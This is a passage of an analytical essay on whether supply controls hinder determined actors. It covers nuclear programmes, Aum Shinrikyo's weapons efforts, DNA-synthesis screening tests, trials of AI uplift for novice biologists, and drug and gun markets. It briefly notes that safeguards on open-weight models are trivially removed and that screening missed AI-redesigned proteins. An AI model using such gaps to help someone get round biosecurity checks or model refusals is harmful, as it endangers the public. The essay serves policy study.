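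The timing fits an effect from supply controls better than Hymans allows. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the 1970s, and a review published by ISSF summarises Eliza Gheorghe's argument that would-be nuclear states found foreign support more easily early in the Cold War than during the détente of the 1970s or after 1991. Several early programmes were also in countries with the world's best physicists, so they would probably have been quick under any rules. Seventeen projects are too few to separate the effects of several causes that changed at about the same time.

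Hymans's measure of management is also hard to check because, as he admits, the quality of state institutions is difficult to measure precisely. A historian who already knows that a project failed will also find bad management more easily. North Korea doesn't fit his argument well, since few governments are more coercive and it still built the bomb.

Still, Iraq and Libya are good evidence that controls did not finally stop either country. After the Gulf War, inspectors found large, well-equipped secret facilities in Iraq, and Hymans thinks a well-motivated team could have built a bomb there within a couple of years. The controls had let the equipment through, but they did force buyers to choose between speed and secrecy. Kamel tried to make up lost time by buying on the black market, and a review of Hymans's book for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) says this exposed the centrifuge programme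 to foreign scrutiny.

Controls and bad management probably each made the other more damaging. Kemp makes this argument about Libya and Iraq, and Hymans accepts that the treaty system closed off the most straightforward routes to the bomb. In an open market, a badly run state could have paid a foreign company to build a complete enrichment plant, train the staff and repair the machines. Under the controls, it could get only parts and drawings and had to organise the work itself, which Libya could not do. Bad management therefore seems the better explanation for the outright failures, and controls seem to explain part of the delay.

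### The states that never started

Hymans counted only countries that began a weapons project. The political scientist Nicholas Miller asked how many others would have begun one. His *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argued that American sanctions look useless because of a selection effect, much as Nooruddin had argued about economic sanctions in general.

Sanctions punish a state for seeking nuclear weapons, for example by cutting aid or trade, whereas export controls withhold the means of making them. From the 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that required penalties, which made the threat believable. Leaders considering a bomb then had to weigh the likely punishment. Countries that relied on the United States for trade, aid or troops had a lot to lose and usually did not start. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes that had little to lose or had already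 decided to accept the punishment, so sanctions against them failed.

Miller tested this with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt existing programmes but had deterred other states from starting them, which helped reduce the rate at which countries sought the bomb. His 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, reports that sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases once a programme had begun.

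In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of the book, reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann says that relying on the three-in-22 figure is like judging a speed limit by the number of tickets without also looking at the drivers who slowed down. He attributes the successes to miscalculation by the target states. South Korea and Taiwan started their programs before the threat of penalties was credible, so the penalties surprised them and they stopped. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down when sanctions proved harsher than they had expected.

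The reviewers found the deterrent effect convincing but questioned how much of it was due to sanctions. Miller compares the years before and after 1976, but other things changed then too. Fuhrmann suggests the comparison may include some of the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Miller's result held when he controlled for treaty membership. Julia Macdonald points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began restricting the market for nuclear goods in the same period. Andrew Coe thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to keep both sides' allies from getting the bomb.

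Miller studied sanctions, so his result doesn't count as a success for export licensing. It does bear on the claim that determined actors will get the tool anyway. People who make that claim can fairly exclude countries that never started a weapons program, since those countries weren't determined actors. But it would be wrong to say that nonproliferation policy made no difference, because some of those countries might have built bombs without it. South Korea and Taiwan are stronger counterexamples because they had started programs.

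Miller's finding may help to explain Hymans's. If the threat of sanctions deterred countries with close ties to the United States, such as South Korea, the countries still seeking weapons were, as a group, worse at running big scientific projects. Part of the low success rate since 1970 would then be a result of policy. Neither Miller nor Hymans tested this, and the slowdown began before the threats became credible, so this can be only part of the explanation.

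Pressure can also backfire. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) warns that some of the most prominent coercive policies are the most likely to do so. Hymans gives the example of Israel's 1981 air strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Saddam had only vague intentions before the raid, but afterwards he released his best nuclear scientist from house arrest and began a serious weapons project.

### North Korea and Iran

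Sanctions deter a state only if it believes that giving up the bomb will spare it from punishment. Miller argued in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the United States had undermined this belief. The United States kept sanctions on Iraq after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, and then invaded. It also helped overthrow Qaddafi eight years after he gave up his own.

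An agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, until Washington abandoned the agreement in the run-up to the Iraq war. North Korea had secretly begun enriching uranium, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. The first North Korean test, in 2006, largely failed, and Hymans says the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. Later tests were more powerful, the largest being the sixth, in 2017, and by 2026 outside estimates put the arsenal at several dozen warheads. North Korea has also made great progress with ballistic missiles, despite what Salisbury calls one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history. A very poor and isolated state did get the bomb, but it took decades.

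Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018, although evidence showed that Iran was complying. Iran then expanded its programme, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapon grade. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites that month. The United Nations restored its sanctions in September, and Davenport's *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback* treats the 2015 agreement as finished. In 2026 the United States and Iran went to war. By then Iran had held Khan's first blueprints for 39 years and had still not tested a bomb. American intelligence agencies had long believed that its leaders stopped organised work on a weapon in 2003, so the delay was partly their own choice, and export controls can explain only some of it.

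## Why have terrorist groups that got the ingredients mostly failed to make mass-casualty weapons?

Libya left centrifuge parts in their crates even though it had a government's money and decades to use them. Terrorist groups have much less money and time and have to hide, but people fear them more because the threat of sanctions does little to deter them. Several have obtained materials for a chemical or biological weapon that they hoped would kill hundreds or thousands of people, but none has caused deaths on that scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in March 1995, came closest and left the best record.

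### What Aum could buy

Aum grew out of a yoga school run by Shoko Asahara, who preached that a final war was coming. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates of its wealth were as high as $1 billion. The money came from members' savings and from businesses such as computer shops. The cult recruited science graduates, including a chemist with a master's degree and Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology who led the biological work.

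Aum's front companies bought chemicals by the tonne, laboratory equipment and a Soviet-designed military helicopter. Much of this was legal. Japan did not ban private groups from making nerve agents until after the Tokyo attack, and the police were slow to search the property of a registered religion. Aum faced almost no access controls, so refused licences can't explain most of what went wrong.

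### Germs and nerve gas

Aum opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after all its candidates lost in a parliamentary election. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes how members made botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and sprayed it from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. The toxin was harmless because their methods were crude, and nobody noticed the attacks. By 1992 the cult had moved on to anthrax, and in 1993 it released spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt. Genetic tests later showed that the cult had used a strain meant for vaccinating animals.

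The cult did better with sarin, a nerve agent. It made small amounts and then built a plant meant to produce about 70 tonnes, but the plant leaked and never ran properly. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and Aum destroyed most of its stock. When its leaders learned in March that a police raid was close, they had an impure batch made within days and released it crudely on five trains. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. A purer batch would probably have killed many more, so the police investigation seems to have saved lives before anyone was arrested.

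*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is the fullest study of both programmes. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row. The prisoners' memories of events more than a decade old may be unreliable, but nobody else knew as much. The team concluded that chemical weapons had been easier for Aum than biological ones. Danzig said at the launch that someone with the right training can follow a chemical recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Endo had trained with viruses rather than bacteria. The team also found that Asahara's authority got the programmes started and funded but distorted them, because his followers were poorly placed to tell him that a weapon didn't work.

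Aum Shinrikyo was a determined actor, and Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) infers from the group's failure, despite its money, staff and motivation, that biological weapons may be much harder to make than people often claim.

### Skill that nobody writes down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, examines failures like this in *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argues that a biological weapons programme depends less on materials than on tacit knowledge and how well the organisation spreads it. Living microbes vary from batch to batch, so workers have to learn by practice what a healthy culture looks like and what to change when one fails. People usually learn this by working beside someone who already knows, which is harder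 in a secret programme that keeps its workers apart. She finds the same obstacles in Aum, in South Africa's small programme and in much larger ones.

The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had money, equipment and written instructions. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of the plant, concludes that these were not enough, because the necessary skills came from the weapons scientists' accumulated experience. Moscow could send experienced people, and Stepnogorsk eventually became able to make anthrax on an industrial scale. The lack of skill therefore delayed the Soviet Union rather than stopping it, but Aum had no experienced weapons scientists to call on and couldn't advertise for them.

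Scholars in an ISSF roundtable praised Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with veterans of the Soviet and American programmes, but her explanation, like Hymans's account of nuclear projects, can be criticised for relying on hindsight. Aum's anthrax was a vaccine strain, which would have been harmless however skilfully the cult had grown it, so lack of access to a dangerous strain may have mattered as much as lack of skill.

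The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 support both explanations. They killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist with decades of experience at an army biodefence laboratory, who had both the strain and the skill. (Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case.)

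### Testing the DNA suppliers

Restrictions on dangerous strains protect less than they used to because companies now make DNA to order. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a piece of the smallpox genome by post. Suppliers responded in 2009 by founding a consortium whose members check both the customer and the ordered sequence, according to Gerhard's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate committee in July 2024 that thousands of skilled people could already build infectious viruses from commercial DNA. These people have the tacit knowledge they need, so the supplier's check is one of the few obstacles left.

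Esvelt's team tested that check with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024) testified that they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers, and that 36 shipped them. The team had disguised the orders only lightly and also obtained the material for ricin, a plant poison, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). Esvelt co-founded a free screening service, so he has an interest in better screening, but a failure rate of 95 per cent leaves little room for exaggeration. The test measured whether firms would refuse an order, not whether an attacker could use what they shipped.

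In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, tested the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. The software missed thousands of these sequences. After its makers updated it, it caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous ones in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked.

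A patch only helps if suppliers use the software. In April 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) now notes that a May 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace those rules. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the remaining arrangement "largely an honor system" and says a supplier that skips the checks may win the orders that others refuse.

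The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers must use screening software that a federal standards institute has verified, check who their customers are, and report flagged orders. Machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not cover private companies or individuals, so it is unlikely to apply to terrorists. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules also do not cover machines already in laboratories, and that biologists have other ways to alter DNA (Wang,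 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, "New US rules on synthetic DNA").

The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also calls for keeping buyers unsure which suppliers are lax. Both goals matter more when suppliers report the orders they refuse. If nine suppliers in ten caught and reported a dangerous order, someone choosing a supplier at random would have a 90 per cent chance of being reported on the first attempt. If suppliers only refused, the same person could keep asking until one accepted.

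### Fertiliser bombs

Home-made explosives take much less skill to make than biological weapons, so preventing attacks depends more on controlling the ingredients. These controls have mostly made bombing harder without stopping it. From 1972 the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted the strongest ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The IRA switched to weaker kinds, which took more work to use, and by the 1990s was building fertiliser bombs of a tonne or more, including the one that wrecked Bishopsgate in London in 1993. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but smugglers kept bringing it from Pakistan, bombers increasingly used another industrial chemical, and roadside bombs kept killing foreign troops.

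The European Union has restricted sales of several explosive ingredients to the public since 2014 and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Bombers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 still made explosives at home. Both attacks came from an organised network with experienced members, the kind of group such a rule is least likely to stop. A lone buyer can also get past a weak check. Before the EU rules, the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik registered a farm business to buy fertiliser without arousing suspicion, and his bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011.

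The United States has had no truck bombing on the scale of the 1993 World Trade Center or 1995 Oklahoma City attacks since, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), but smaller bombs went off in Boston in 2013 and in New York and New Jersey in 2016. Federal fertiliser rules don't explain the absence of larger bombings, because Congress ordered a register of ammonium nitrate buyers in 2007 and the government never finished it. Voluntary checks by sellers and better police work may have helped, but nobody has separated their effects.

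### How much can two cases prove?

Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol or to use anthrax (Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters). That is very little evidence. If every attempt had the same chance of causing mass casualties, two failures in two attempts would not rule out a chance as high as 78 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and even ten failures in ten would not rule out 26 per cent.

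Other cases add a little evidence. Al-Qaeda had a small anthrax project in Afghanistan until the American invasion of 2001 but never produced a weapon. Islamic State held the Iraqi city of Mosul, with its university laboratories, for three years, but the mustard gas it made killed few people. The attempts missing from the record probably nearly all failed or were abandoned, because an attack that killed thousands, unlike the theft of a design, would be very hard to hide. Small attacks can go unrecognized, however. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning by contaminating restaurant salad bars, and for about a year officials blamed the restaurants' staff.

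The past record is also a good guide only if conditions stay similar. Aum's scientists relied on textbooks and one another, but a similar group today could also ask an AI model what it was doing wrong.

### Teaching beginners with AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled trial of that possibility. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous questions. Nobody taught them any biology, so they had to work out how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that laboratories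 use for research. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those with the internet alone. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent, just short of statistical significance) and got further through most procedures before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

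So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist would have to find. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI companies, though the funders had no authority over the design.

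People failed because of bad advice as well as missing hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task, which 12 of the 77 people with AI completed. Only 29 of the 77 used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and the others often went wrong because the AI had given them bad advice. Of the 29, 41 per cent succeeded. They may have been the more able participants, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else to that rate. Models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, but nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with them.

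AI already helps beginners a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on these tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. On a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and leading experts 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent without any human help, so the novices were getting only part of the help the models could give.

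How much this matters depends on how much skill an attack takes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills. All three work at SecureBio, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger safeguards, but the trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard because it depends on practice. Far fewer managed the later steps. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan quoted by Hindustan Times, says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, textbooks alone can't teach someone to work out why an experiment failed, but AI models are helping with this.

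In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI in the laboratory. They presumably expected a much smaller increase in outbreaks than in laboratory success because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the disease. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology there, says her team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download, was trivial and cheap. She therefore wants obstacles at every stage, including checks on DNA orders, because a plotter who gets past a model's refusals still has to buy the materials.

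## What happens to supply where attempts and prices can be counted?

Terrorists have made too few known attempts at biological weapons for anyone to measure how much controls change their chances of success. Illegal markets offer far more cases. Millions of Americans buy illegal drugs, thousands buy guns they cannot legally own, and the prices they pay are a rough measure of how hard these goods are to get.

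Drug markets also leave better records than spying does. A spy agency can hide its successes and failures, but a dealer has to let customers find him. Some of those customers are undercover police officers, who record what they paid and have a laboratory measure the drug's purity. Hospitals and employers test people for drugs whether or not a law has just changed. Drug laws take effect on known dates, which often differ between states, so researchers can compare a state that has a new rule with one that doesn't have it yet. The customs records used to estimate how much extra Russia pays for sanctioned chips have some of these advantages, but they cover one country in one war.

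The determined actors in the drug trade are the people who make and smuggle the drugs, since they keep going after a setback and risk long prison sentences. Many drug users don't count as determined, because they would cut down if the price rose.

### The 1995 crackdown

Small laboratories can make the stimulant methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. These two chemicals are called precursors because they become part of the finished drug. Methamphetamine producers can easily replace the other ingredients, but few companies make the precursors because doing so takes a large chemical plant. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country.

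Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared records from before and after the crackdown. In California the price of methamphetamine rose from $30 to $100 a gram in four months, and purity fell from 90 per cent to less than 20. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, drug treatment admissions fell 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

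The price returned to $30 within another four months, but purity took about 18 months to return to 85 per cent of its old level. For much of that time buyers paid the old price for a much weaker drug, so the price alone would overstate how quickly supply recovered. If the highest price and the lowest purity coincided, the cost of a pure gram rose from about $33 to about $500. Hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were also close to their earlier levels after 18 months.

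The crackdown thus set producers back only about a year and a half, even though it hit a chokepoint without warning. The evidence is weaker because the whole country lost supply at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. But the fall was so large and sudden that coincidence is unlikely.

### Cold medicine

According to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), producers adapted partly by switching to products the law did not cover. A 1988 federal law regulated the two precursors as bulk powder but not as tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets, and a 1996 law tightened controls on sales of other medicines but exempted blister packs. Many American producers ended up extracting the precursor from ordinary cold remedies.

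Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the remedies themselves. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 made shops keep a log of buyers. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could separate the effect of the laws from changes happening everywhere, such as a decline in the number of laboratories that was already under way.

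The laws cut the number of laboratories that police discovered by about 36 per cent. The logbooks probably helped police find laboratories, so the true fall in laboratories was probably larger. Small laboratories declined most, so production capacity fell less, by about a quarter. But the price hardly moved from its average of $49 a gram, and purity, if anything, rose slightly. The share of workers who tested positive did not change, and the estimate rules out a change of more than a tenth. The price and purity figures come from police purchases, which are not a random sample, but the drug test results are consistent with them.

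Imports from Mexico are the most likely reason. They increased around the time the laws came in, and the DEA estimated that small domestic laboratories supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker similarly concluded that making the medicines prescription-only can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably has little effect on use. Closing laboratories still has some value, since they produce toxic waste and can catch fire.

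### Wholesalers and shops

James Cunningham has led twelve studies of 26 precursor rules in the United States, Canada and Mexico. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews them and finds that rules aimed at wholesalers and importers often had large effects, while federal rules aimed at shops had little or none. One of the largest effects came from the closure of a Mexican company in 2007, after its head was suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. Mexico banned nearly all use of the two precursors the following year, but the ban had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the closure had already removed so much of the supply.

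A 1989 American rule had effects for one to three years, and some later controls had effects for up to eight. Giommoni admires this research but doubts parts of it. The studies find that controls on the chemicals used to make cocaine changed American prices and purity immediately, even though cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street. One study dates Mexico's restrictions from January 2005 and two others from November. Two Canadian rules in 2003 seem to have made American methamphetamine purer, and nobody has explained this well.

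Giommoni is most confident about the American methamphetamine rules of the 1990s, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia agree. But James Cunningham's team credits a federal rule from August 1995 with cutting California's hospital admissions by 48 per cent, while Dobkin and Nicosia attribute almost the same fall to the crackdown a few months earlier. It is therefore unclear how much of the well-established drop in supply each measure caused.

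Mexican producers eventually switched from pseudoephedrine to a recipe based on another chemical, which at first gave a less potent drug. By the end of 2010, this recipe accounted for 69 per cent of the samples that a DEA laboratory tested. Producers later solved the potency problem. DEA (2019) reports that samples from the second half of 2018 averaged 97.5 per cent purity, and that the price of a pure gram fell from $68 to $56 between 2013 and 2017. Adjusted for inflation, $56 is about what a pure gram cost in California before the 1995 crackdown. Two decades of controls had therefore not made methamphetamine permanently scarcer or worse, although hospital admissions had fallen at times.

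### Fentanyl

Controls on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, may have had more lasting success. American deaths from synthetic opioid overdoses peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) use American and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions to argue that the drug had become scarcer. Canada has very different drug policies, but its deaths rose and fell at about the same time, which makes a purely American cause, such as better treatment, less likely.

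According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, the researchers think the most likely cause of the shortage is restrictions on precursors, many of which came from China. Vangelov says tens of thousands of people are alive because of the shortage. The evidence is less clear than for the 1995 crackdown, because the researchers inferred the shortage from indirect signs and can't tie it to one event on a known date. They also don't know how long it will last. Producers can still turn to other chemicals and methods, but the decline has already lasted longer than many experts would have expected.

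### Buying a gun in Chicago

*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) found that many criminals in Chicago, which then banned most handguns, had a good deal of trouble getting a gun. This is surprising because guns last for decades, which should make them harder to control than drugs, and because they were plentiful. In the mid-2000s Americans owned 200 to 250 million guns, and thieves stole more than 500,000 a year. The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, one of the team, interviewed gang members, thieves, gun brokers and others in a poor area of Chicago's South Side.

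Young men outside the gangs had paid $250 to $400 for their guns. Brokers said most of theirs sold for $150 to $350. The guns were mostly pistols that cost $50 to $100 on legal websites. Brokers charged a fee of $30 to $50. They also said that 30 to 40 per cent of the deals they tried to arrange fell through, because they couldn't get a gun, couldn't agree with the customer on a meeting place, or suspected the customer of working for the police. Only one of 17 regular thieves said he could find a gun in less than a week. Ammunition was even scarcer. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, which would have bought 500 legally.

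Venkatesh chose his interviewees partly for convenience, but a survey of about 1,200 people under arrest in Chicago found broadly similar results. The median price was lower, at $150. Of those who had never owned a handgun but might want one, 61 per cent thought it would take more than a week to get one.

Cook and colleagues blame the combination of illegality and a small market. They estimate that the area, with about 48,000 residents, had at most 1,400 gun sales and at least 200,000 cocaine sales a year. Cocaine users buy often, so they get to know their dealers. Someone who buys a gun once every several years has to find a stranger willing to sell one, and each has reason to fear that the other is a robber or a police officer. Gangs could easily have sold guns too, but mostly chose not to because guns brought police attention that hurt the drug business.

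The handgun ban seems to have mattered less. The researchers estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides that involved a gun. After the ban began in 1982, that share fell less in Chicago's county than in the surrounding counties. The researchers give more weight to police pressure and to the city's low rate of gun ownership, which predated the ban. The ban may still have helped by keeping licensed gun shops out of the city.

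Prices and delays varied between buyers. Cook and Ludwig observe in *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market* that some well-connected criminals get guns easily while others find it difficult and expensive. Among arrestees in Chicago, 30 per cent of gang members had owned a gun, compared with 19 per cent of non-members. Many of Venkatesh's interviewees said they had joined or stayed in a gang to keep their access to guns.

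The obstacles probably keep guns out of some crimes. Armed robbers in the United States used guns in only about 27 per cent of personal robberies, although a robbery with a gun brought in more than twice as much as one with another weapon. Longer sentences for using a gun may partly explain why robbers didn't use them more often.

### Making one at home

Someone who can't find a seller can now make a gun. The easiest method has been to finish a kit of parts, which American companies long sold without serial numbers or background checks. American police recovered about 1,600 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and more than 27,000 in 2023, according to federal tracing figures. Some of the increase must come from police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns, which are still a small share of the several hundred thousand that police trace each year. The law didn't treat the kits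 as guns, so most buyers had no control to evade. In 2022 the government began to require serial numbers and background checks for many kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025.

3D printing removes the need for a kit seller, since anyone can download a design and print most of the parts. The user still needs some skill and ammunition, which was the scarcer item in Chicago. In 2019 a gunman in Halle, Germany, attacked a synagogue with home-made weapons, some with printed parts. They jammed repeatedly, and he failed to get inside, though he killed two people nearby. Rebels in Myanmar printed guns after the 2021 coup but preferred factory-made weapons when they could get them. The home-made guns were worse, but a poor gun can be good enough for some purposes. In 2022 a man in Japan, which has some of the world's strictest gun laws, killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe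 with a gun he had built without a printer.

Because of the selection effect, neither cases like these nor the figures for recovered guns show how often people who try to build a gun succeed.

### Does crime just move elsewhere?

When American states restricted cold medicine, the supply of methamphetamine shifted to Mexico. Criminologists call this displacement, and critics predict it for almost any measure against crime. They expect, for example, that better locks on one street will send burglars to the next.

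In 2008 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, such as locks, lighting and cameras. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that they found displacement in 26 per cent of the cases where researchers had looked for it. In 27 per cent, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, perhaps because offenders did not know exactly where it stopped. When crime did move, it was usually less than the measure had prevented.

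These percentages are shares of 574 checks in 102 evaluations, not shares of crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and that the figures are a general guide. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a later review of police operations focused on particular places, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly called displacement "far from inevitable". They thought a fall in crime nearby was more likely, although they could not test all of this statistically.

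Evaluations like these mostly look for displacement nearby and soon afterwards, so they can miss an offender who moves to another city or takes up another crime. Many offenders also commit a crime only when it is easy, so the results are weak evidence about determined actors. Drug production, unlike burglary, has customers who still want the drug when police close a laboratory and will pay someone else to supply it. Supply is therefore likely to shift to other producers when a control affects only some of them, as the cold-medicine laws did. That shift is harder when all producers depend on the same few suppliers, as many did in 1995.

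### Trying again

A buyer whose deal fails can try again. If 30 to 40 per cent of gun deals fail, and each attempt is independent of the last, 94 to 97 per cent of buyers will have a gun within three attempts.

An invented example shows how repeated attempts affect the success of a harder project. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, so that an attempt succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time. A control cuts one step's chance to 30 per cent, which lowers the success rate to 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or 20 per cent. With one attempt a year, the average wait rises from 1.7 to 5.1 years. The chance of ten failures in a row is about 11 per cent, so 89 per cent of groups still succeed within ten years. Someone who looked only at the outcome after ten years would think the control had done little, though it had lengthened the average wait by more than three years.

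That result assumes that groups lose only time when they fail. If each failed attempt also carries a 20 per cent chance that the police catch the group and stop it for good, the chance of ever succeeding is *S* = *p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)*S*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and 0.8(1 − *p*) is the chance that the group fails but stays free to try again. This gives *S* = *p* / (1 − 0.8(1 − *p*)). Eventually, 88 per cent of groups succeed without the control and 55 per cent with it. The risk of arrest has much more effect with the control because groups fail more often, which gives the police more chances to catch them.

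The example also assumes that every group has the same 30 per cent chance at the hard step on each attempt. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of groups know a supplier and get through that step at least 90 per cent of the time, as before, while the others never get through. If the supplier never fails them, 20 per cent of first attempts across all groups still succeed, but only 30 per cent of groups ever succeed, however long they try. Figures on first attempts would be the same in both situations. Chicago's gun market seems to lie somewhere between them, since the right contacts made a large difference, but people without them could join a gang.

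## How well have controls on AI chips held?

AI chips should suit export controls as well as any technology does. The DEA's 1995 crackdown hurt methamphetamine producers because so many of them relied on two suppliers, and AI chips come from almost as few places. Nvidia and a few other American companies design nearly all of the best ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A developer of a leading AI model also uses tens of thousands of chips at once, mounted in heavy servers that a smuggler has to send as freight, with paperwork.

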